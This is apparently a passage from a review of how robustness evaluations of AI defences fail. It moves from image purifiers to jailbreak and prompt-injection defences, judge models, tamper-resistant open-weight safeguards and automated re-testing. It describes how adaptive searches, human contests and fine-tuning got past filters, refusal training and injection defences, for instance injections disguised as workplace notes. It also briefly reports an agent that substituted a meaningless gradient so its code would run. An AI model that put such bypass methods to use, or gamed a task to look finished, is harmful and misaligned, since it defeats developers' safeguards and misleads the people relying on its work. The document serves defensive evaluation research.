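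Researchers were still proposing purifiers in 2026, and they tested them in very different ways. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's protocol and describes the surrogate as the most precise gradient approximation available. That description is defensible among approximations, but exact gradients were available by then. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again. But its white-box test relies on BPDA, with up to 200 steps to make up for the approximate gradient. More steps may not help if the gradient points in a poor direction, and BPDA had left DiffPure with over 80% robust accuracy. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also tested its purifier, which is used in detecting faked speech, with BPDA and EoT because full backpropagation was too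 demanding.

Two other 2026 papers used full gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) combines them with AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training, but notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent uses to make decisions, and includes checks on the attack itself. Rescoring the finished images with 32 fresh noise draws changed the results by at most 2.6 points. But running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the standard attack had stopped too early. When the team raised the perturbation bound to 128/255 on 10 pages, two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. That would be the same warning sign as in Sabre's results if the attacker could alter the whole image and the agent could not do about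 as well by guessing.

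## Twelve defences for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers write text to get round that training. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer has tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and hopes the model will follow them. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, which can send messages, change files or make purchases.

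Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against these threats and got past all of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### From pixels to text

Attacks on images have a perturbation bound, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for text. A jailbreak can be any length and need not resemble a harmless request. Without an agreed bound, a re-tester can't exceed it by mistake, as the first attack on the self-ensemble did. However, a robustness figure means little without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

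Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot move a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss, as they could with the brightness of a pixel. Gradient attacks have to estimate a direction and then jump to a real word, whose effect may be quite different from the estimate. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to tune about 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and note that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Because text has no equivalent of PGD, a failed automated attack is even weaker evidence of security than it was for images.

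It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but deciding whether a paragraph of text is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave that decision to another model, called a judge, which also makes mistakes.

### Static test sets and small budgets

The most common weak test uses a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the usual practice as running a benchmark on the model without the defence and then with it, and reporting the fall in attack success. But attacks written before the defence existed cannot have been designed to defeat it, and the designers may have trained their defence on similar examples.

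Newer models can make a static test useless. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, has an agent handle simulated messages and bookings that contain injected instructions. When Nasr's team ran the benchmark's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the attack never succeeded, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate. An adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

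*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported perfect security on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks with a simple pair of filters between the agent and its tools. The paper concluded that the benchmarks needed improving because they had flawed measures of success, programming errors and, most importantly, weak attacks.

The other common weak test runs a general-purpose attack from an earlier paper on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. Such an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with security. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tried a published attack that learns from rewards. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero, so the attack had nothing to learn from, much like PGD when the gradient is zero. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness, because "a failed optimization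 run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it claims protection only against fixed attacks.

### Four families of defence

Nasr's team used gradient attacks, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search that revises promising attempts, and human contestants. For each defence they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. They checked every successful attack by hand.

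Prompting defences change the instructions the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time on AgentDojo, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third method, RPO, adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks. It failed against 98% of adaptive jailbreaks.

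The 1% figure exaggerates how effective Spotlighting had appeared. It comes from a model already trained to resist injections, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

The second family of defences trains the model on known attacks. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets injections, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with adversarial training on images, which worked only when the attack ran inside the training loop.

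Filters are separate classifiers that look for malicious text before or after the main model runs. The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop legitimate messages.

The last family relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. Its designers reported that it missed almost no injections, but the attacks in the re-test bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a different one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused it. On Llama 3.3, the search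 succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with details of how it works.

The table gives the AgentDojo results. All columns but the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or for MetaSecAlign's own model. "Ordinary tasks" are those the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
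| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% (2% reported) | 96% | not applicable |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues wrote that the prompting defences made models no more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, that gap is too large for the choice of scenarios to explain, although the search's results varied a lot from run to run. The team expected a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

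The twelve defences were hand-picked, like the thirteen re-tested in 2020, so the results do not give a general failure rate. The team also left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection could not change the plan in most of the team's scenarios. But such an agent cannot react to what it reads. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these defences, CaMeL, on AgentDojo with fixed attacks. CaMeL cut attack success from 62.5% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.0% to 42.5%.

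### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr's team also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched how it responded and tried again, without knowing which defence it had, if any. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, so a designer who relied on the search alone would have counted the other nine as secure.

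The comparison favours the people, because it counts up to several hundred of them as a single attacker, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Some defences may still have slowed people down. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. These rates are rough because participants included both experts and beginners, and they submitted as often as they liked.

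### When the judge is wrong

AgentDojo can check automatically whether an agent took the attacker's action, though even there the team needed people to settle some disputed cases. Jailbreak tests depend much more on judge models. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of harmless answers and misses a share $\beta$ of harmful ones. *ATTCK-R* (2026) gives the attack success rate that researchers would then observe:

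$$\text{observed} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{true} + \alpha\cdot(1-\text{true})$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The published error rates imply that a purpose-built classifier would have put the attack success rate on these answers at 53%, and three general chat models would have put it at 36%, 8% and 3%. The classifier rarely missed harm but flagged about 16% of harmless answers, so a defence that let through 2% of attacks would appear to let through about 18%. The chat models mostly erred by missing harm, so a weak defence could look excellent. They were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges might do better.

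A judge's verdict can also depend on an answer's style instead of its content. When Gao put harmless framing around harmful answers, each chat model changed its verdict on at least 57% of the answers it had correctly flagged. A defence that taught a model to sound more cautious while still complying could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without making anyone safer.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that a judge's accuracy changes with the attack, the model and the type of request. This means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot be measured once and then used in the formula to find the true rate in every case. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better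 than chance. The sample excluded every answer the first judge had passed as safe, including the easy refusals, so the judges would probably be more accurate across all answers.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as DiffPure's random failures did. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers and so counting the attack as a success. One attack in Schwinn's study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. On one model, its reported success rate was the highest of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the team corrected for false alarms.

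Automated attackers can exploit the same weakness. While attacking StruQ, Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker found inputs that scored highly but gave no information about the defence. This is one reason the team checked its results by hand.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model as well as prompt it. A short round of this retraining, called fine-tuning, usually removes the model's refusals. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, which scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material. They reported that no other method they tested gave significant resistance to every attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR, which simulates tampering during training. They called it robust to a wide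 range of attackers but acknowledged that its robustness varied against fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small number of parameters.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the designers' released models and kept to attacks within each defence's stated threat model. Small details of the evaluation changed the outcome:

- **Random order.** The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's training data in the same order. Qi's team shuffled it and ran each attack five times. At two of the three main learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.
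- **Training software.** A widely used fine-tuning library made the attacks on both defences more reliable than the designers' own code did.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they could wreck the model. A gentler schedule avoided this, and the attack then worked consistently.
- **Prompt format.** The first TAR model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, no better than guessing. When the team put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

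Qi's team repeated three attacks on TAR, running each five times. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third only partly worked, but the best run of each brought the score on the biology questions above 60%, close to the original model's. The published figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the difference doesn't imply an error. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

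The unstable training resembles gradient masking, because the knowledge was still in the model and the defence mainly disrupted one way of recovering it. A second TAR model fixed the problem with the chat format but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and similar safeguards are also vulnerable to attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The designers claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, so these attacks don't contradict their claims, but an attacker who has the weights can carry them out.

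### Defences that test themselves adaptively

By late 2026, some designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. One such defence, RATION, limits the actions an agent may take and the total risk it may accumulate during a task. On one part of a recent benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against it 6.4% of the time, and two automated attacks optimised against it succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues traced most of these successes to altered descriptions of the agent's tools, which they had treated as trustworthy in their threat model. They added a check on the descriptions, reran the attacks and measured a success rate of 1.2%. That figure is convincing only if the rerun attacks were also optimised against the new check.

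The rival defences in that comparison faced the same attack texts, which the team had optimised against RATION. The most successful set got past the rivals between 24% and 57% of the time. Reusing the texts doesn't give RATION an unfair advantage, since an attack tailored to one defence should usually hurt that defence most. But the rivals were still tested only on a fixed list of texts, and attacks optimised against each of them would probably succeed more often.

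*MINE* (2026) has the same imbalance. Its designers built an attack to get past their own filter, then tested every defence on the resulting documents. The attack succeeded against MINE 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another, and the designers called MINE the only usable defence under this attack. They did not show that this holds for attacks aimed at the other defences.

*CoER* (2026) trains a defender and an attacker against each other. After training, its designers froze the defender and kept training the attacker against it, and the attacker succeeded in at most seven of 1,187 cases. In a separate test, a frozen attacker did better against the comparison models when it had more chances to inject text, which suggests that CoER's low figures don't simply come from a broken attack. But the comparison models again faced an attacker that could not adapt to them.

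Other papers still rely on fixed attacks. *TERM* (2026) uses the same attack texts for every defence on a given model so that differences in results come from the defence and not from chance, but this doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could do. *CounterSteer* (2026) replays attacks that people had devised against other models, and its designers state that this was "not live adaptation against our defense". Only about 7% of the replayed attacks worked even on the undefended model, so the defence had few successful attacks to prevent.

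Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked each defence separately. They tested 21 combinations of defence and agent on mock web pages with deceptive pop-ups, and judged success from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs rather than with a judge model. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. SnapGuard had done much better on those pages, but on one type of agent, attack success against it rose from 15.9% to 80.6% under the adaptive attacks.

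Zhang's team also retrained one detector on their attack pages, which cut attack success to 0%. The retrained detector then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-up pages for one type of agent and 77% for the other. They compare the 0% with earlier success rates from the fixed pages, so it is not evidence that the retrained detector would stop a new adaptive attack.

### What an imperfect filter can still do

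Defenders can reply that many real attackers are not experts who can make hundreds of queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to add and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", so they are useful as part of a larger defence. Qi and colleagues think that a safeguard that fails against a determined attacker could still make an attack harder, or stop an ordinary user from removing a model's refusals by accident.

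The AgentDojo results partly support this reply. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the adaptive search succeeded against PIGuard, it typically needed 46 queries, compared with 13 against the undefended model. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and still let through half of the fixed attacks that had worked on the undefended model.

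How long a filter keeps out unskilled attackers also depends on whether they can copy a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them on two other models with the same defences. The pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average, and when attacks transfer that well, one skilled attacker can supply many unskilled ones. But *CounterSteer* examined human-written attacks and found that only 14.3% of resubmissions to a second model worked.

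## Checks that expose a faulty evaluation

Readers can spot many faulty evaluations without inventing a new attack. Some checks need only the published figures and take a few minutes, others need the code, and the most demanding one involves rebuilding part of the model. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues gathered the easier ones into a checklist. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of.

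They also warned that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". An ineffective defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry's group, one of the strongest defences known, fails some of them. A failed check is therefore a reason to examine the attack more closely, but it does not prove that the defence is ineffective.

### What the published figures can reveal

The quickest check is to look for results that no classifier could achieve, such as high accuracy at a bound where an attacker can turn every image grey. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST, where more than half of the digits are at a Euclidean distance of less than 9 from a digit with a different label. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn one digit into the other, so no accurate classifier can resist them on most digits. This check finds only gross errors, and the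 self-ensemble's 72%, for example, broke no such limit.

A reader can also compare the attacks in a paper with each other, because accuracy should fall as attacks take more steps. On a dataset of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy rose under attack and kept rising with more steps, from 91.21% under FGSM to 95.40% under 7-step PGD and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. This check can't reveal a fault if the gradient is exactly zero, because one step and a hundred steps both return the original image.

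Accuracy should also fall steadily as the bound grows, and eventually reach zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers trained on voting data, and on one network the success of APGD did not rise steadily with the bound. Two other networks had gradients of zero because they were so confident that the numbers exceeded the computer's precision, as in defensive distillation, although nobody had added a defence to hide the gradients. A graph of accuracy against the bound is less useful if it stops early, and designers choose where it stops. A curve that falls but levels off well above zero still points to a weak attack.

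Baselines need checking too, because a new defence can look strong when the defences it is compared with look weak. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out that the Sabre paper reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a bound of 0.3, when the correct figure is about 90%. Diallo and Patras also compared Sabre with ME-Net without mentioning that Tramèr's team had broken ME-Net four years earlier, although they told Carlini they had known this. Readers need to know the correct figures to notice such errors, and public leaderboards now supply many of these figures.

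Long tables of attacks can also mislead by reporting each attack's result separately. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images, with no overlap. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker can try both on every image, so the true figure is at most 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the best attack for each image before averaging. They also advise against running several nearly identical attacks, which tend to fail on the same images.

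### Rerunning the attack

A reader who has the code can try random noise first. The checklist suggests at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is faulty. If none does, that is only weak evidence that the gradient attack works, because even undefended models often withstand random changes.

Gradient-free attacks search much more efficiently. They should do worse than gradient attacks on nearly every image, not just on average, so an image on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds is worth examining. These attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image. In 2019 they also did poorly against models that behave randomly, so their failure against the self-ensemble or DiffPure would have been weak evidence of robustness.

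An even simpler check is to double the number of attack steps. If accuracy falls, the original attack stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the self-ensemble for 500 steps, without adapting it to the defence. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.6%, compared with 47.9% under AutoAttack. More steps don't help when the gradient is zero or points the wrong way.

An evaluator can also switch off parts of the defence. If the defence relies on randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choices and attack again. The attack should now succeed, and if it doesn't, something else is blocking it.

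Removing a component from a defence can give ambiguous results. When Zhang's team attacked a version of the self-ensemble without CrossMax, its voting rule, the attack worked much better. This could mean either that CrossMax had made the model robust or that it had been masking the gradient. The images that fooled the version without CrossMax also cut the full defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%, which suggests masking.

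### Plotting the loss

A plot of the loss can show why an attack fails. The evaluator chooses one direction $d_1$ that leads from the image $x$ to a known adversarial example and a random direction $d_2$ at right angles to it, then plots

$$L(x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2)$$

for a range of values of $a$ and $b$. A smooth slope is easy for PGD to climb. For the self-ensemble, the surface was covered in spikes. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the random choices, it became much smoother but kept a large dip that could trap an attack. When they averaged over many random choices instead, the overall slope became clear, though small spikes remained. The plots therefore suggested using EoT before the team had built the full attack.

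Such a plot covers two directions out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and drawing it requires an adversarial example to aim for. Smoothness also doesn't measure robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained to recognise clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better. The study used one small architecture and one simple dataset, but its results are a reason to use these plots to diagnose attacks rather than to rank defences.

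### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into automatic alarms. Their software watches a gradient attack as it runs and reports six kinds of trouble:

| Indicator | What sets it off | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | BPDA |
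| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EoT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example, moves on and returns a harmless image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | A better stand-in or loss |
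| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Silent success, a newly discovered problem, occurs when an attack fools the model but returns an image that doesn't. For example, PGD can fool the model at step 12 and move back to a correctly classified image by step 20. The versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, silent success occurred on 23% of images.

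Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on evaluations already known to be wrong. The attack on the diverse ensemble had not converged on any image, and running it for 100 steps instead of 10 cut accuracy from 48% to 0%. For k-winners-take-all, the indicators detected unstable predictions, and the suggested repairs cut accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still flagged a problem after the repairs, which was correct because Tramèr's team had already built a stronger attack. No indicator flagged a problem in a sound evaluation of an adversarially trained model.

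The last indicator may raise false alarms. It flagged all six recent robust models that the team tested, and the team called those evaluations unreliable. But one of the six is apparently the 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled photographs, and later attacks have not brought its accuracy noticeably below its leaderboard figure. An attack can get stuck when it may change an image by any amount and still work well when it is limited to small changes.

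An evaluation that triggers none of the six indicators doesn't prove that the defence is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. Fixing a transfer failure or a bad loss still takes someone who understands the defence.

### A unit test for attacks

All these checks look for side effects of a failing attack. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing the attack directly, on a model where the right answer is known. In software engineering, a unit test runs one part of a program on an input with a known correct output. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example near each image and see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

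1. Make many slightly altered copies that lie well inside the perturbation bound, and one or more copies exactly on its edge. With a bound of 8/255, the inner copies might differ by up to 4/255 and the edge copy by 8/255.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, but stop before its last layer and save the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer on these features to answer "inner" or "edge". It must classify every copy correctly, or the evaluator skips the image.
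4. Run the original attack on the rebuilt model, starting from the unaltered image. The model calls this image "inner", and at least one permitted change makes it answer "edge", so a competent attack should succeed.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack takes steps, to see how easy the task is.

The rest of the network keeps whatever hides its gradients, so an attack that is ineffective against the original defence for that reason should also do poorly against the modified network. The evaluator also scales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because very large logits alone can make an attack fail.

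The attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and does much better than random search. The test gets harder with more inner copies and easier with more edge copies. Zimmermann's team recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does almost as well, a pass is not evidence that the attack is strong.

Defences with detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. A weak attack could pass this version by ignoring a detector that rarely reacts, so in the second the attack must find an input that the detector rejects.

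Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed, including those of thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and the noise-based detector *The Odds are Odd*. Others had already broken most of the defences, so the more convincing results come from two that nobody had yet re-tested. The original attack on one scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example on 96% of images. The team found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they froze these and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

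Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the designers had set up a sound attack wrongly, so that it moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not expose this because the rebuilt model never misclassifies an unaltered image. In the other, random search succeeded on over 75% of images, and the team could not make the test harder.

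Four later attacks also failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. They refuted the published claims but probably missed further adversarial examples. So when an attack fails the test, a low success rate can't be trusted, but any adversarial examples it found are still valid.

The original evaluation of the self-ensemble found the planted adversarial examples for only 60% of images. Its failure to find ones that had not been planted was therefore weak evidence that none existed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have run this test before publishing, since it had appeared two years earlier.

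### Which check would have caught which case

| Case | Signs in the paper | Checks that need the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A black-box attack beat the white-box one | Unit test |
| Defense-GAN | An attack with no limit usually failed | Unconstrained attack |
| k-winners-take-all | No clear sign | More steps, a loss plot, unstable predictions, unit test |
| ME-Net | The adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one | EoT |
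| *The Odds are Odd* | No clear sign | Unit test |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten small steps | More steps, incomplete optimisation |
| Masked TRADES runs | None in the PGD score | Gradient-free attack |
| Sabre | Impossible accuracy, higher accuracy under attack, a wrong baseline | Reading and correcting the gradient code |
| Self-ensemble | Lower accuracy at individual stages of AutoAttack | More steps, a loss plot, unit test |
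| First re-test of the self-ensemble | No clear sign | Measuring the finished images |
| DiffPure | A large drop without fresh noise | Exact gradients, more random draws |
| Twelve language-model defences | Often only fixed attacks or small budgets | The same attack on the undefended model, then an adaptive attack |

The signs in the table are clearer in hindsight. Those for DiffPure and the self-ensemble, for example, were only hints, and a careful reader could reasonably have explained them in other ways. Most of the image checks have no direct equivalent for language models, but the checklist's advice to attack an undefended model first carries over well. Following it would have shown that the fixed AgentDojo attack was useless on GPT-5 Mini.

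### Automating the checks

A language model can recognise impossible figures in a paper when pointed to them. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, directed it to a particular figure or paragraph, and asked it to name one worrying thing. It correctly explained why the accuracy at a bound of 0.5 was impossible and why accuracy should not rise under attack. But Carlini already knew where the errors were, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have found them alone, or how often it would have objected to a sound paper.

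Other tools screen models before running the attacks that need the most computation. Talluri reports that when the screening step in AUTO-ART, an open-source test suite, flagged a configuration for gradient masking, it was right 92% of the time. The other 8% were false alarms, but these figures cover only flagged configurations, so they don't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

A full re-test is much harder to automate. To measure how well language models can carry one out, Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* in March 2025. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. The benchmark has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An attack counts as successful if it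 cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The paper gives the count for the second figure as six of 51 in one place and nine in another.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. The team divided the work into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made a many-step attack work on 11. In one case it replaced a difficult gradient with the sum of the pixels, which allowed the program to run but gave the attack no useful direction. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library.

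The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of real defences and that the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. The public record of the runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. Models have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so 37% is probably a poor guide to what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents can devise stronger attacks on language models than the published attacks, and proposed such automated testing as the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

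Automated re-tests are already in use for prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections against each defence instead of reusing a fixed list. It covered ten defences, five models and six sets of tasks, and often found much higher attack success rates than the fixed tests had. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate near its minimum. The generated injections raised the rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts how the agent may use its tools.

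An automated re-test can itself be too weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, tried AutoDojo on the AgentDojo tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo's injections did little better than the original ones, so the paper leaves this setting out of its adaptive results and concludes that a proper test there would need different attacks.

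## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Almost every defence that researchers later broke had looked secure because an attack on it failed. The attacks failed for different reasons, which affect both how to fix a test and how far to trust the next test.

### Five kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | The model's own gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples | Defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, some TRADES runs, the self-ensemble |
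| Coding error | The program does not run the attack that the evaluator intended | Sabre, several attacks on diffusion purifiers, the first re-test of the self-ensemble |
| Weak or unadapted test | The attack runs correctly but stops too early or ignores part of the defence | ME-Net, the diverse ensemble, most of the twelve language-model defences |
| Wrong success measure | The evaluator aims for, or counts, something other than what the attacker wants | *The Odds are Odd*, the test that tried to fool every detector at once, jailbreak tests with unreliable judges |
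| A single run of a random system | One result stands in for all the tries an attacker could make | DiffPure, RepNoise, TAR |

A masked gradient, a coding error or a weak attack makes the search for adversarial examples less effective. An evaluator who uses the wrong success measure or relies on a single run may miscount the results of a search that worked. More computing power therefore doesn't fix every faulty evaluation. For example, a longer attack on DiffPure would not have shown how often the same image fools the defence when it is tried again.

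Masked gradients and coding errors can look identical from outside, but a masked gradient hinders a careless attacker. A distilled network itself returns gradients of zero, whereas Sabre's first release had a usable gradient that only the designers' test program discarded. An attacker who wrote new code would have met no obstacle.

Several cases belong in more than one row, so a re-tester who finds one fault has good reason to look for others. Sabre's later releases contained rounding steps that masked the gradient inside the defence. Better gradients lowered DiffPure's published figure, and counting repeated tries lowered it again.

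Wrong success measures cause the most trouble with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a defence that filters a model's answers with a classifier much like the judge that scores the test. The filter and the judge tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can score almost perfectly without stopping them. A defence can also get a perfect security score by refusing every request. With an image classifier, testing accuracy on unaltered pictures would reveal this problem at once, but no single test measures how useful a general-purpose chatbot remains.

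The cases also differ in how much robustness the defences showed under corrected tests. Sabre had little or none, while the self-ensemble and DiffPure kept some. Finding a fault in a test therefore undermines the published figure without showing how robust the defence is.

### Why most errors flatter the defence

An attack is a search for adversarial examples, and most mistakes in the search make it find fewer of them. A reversed sign, a missing gradient or a badly chosen step size leaves some undiscovered, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. If someone checks the results, no mistake in the search can produce a false adversarial example.

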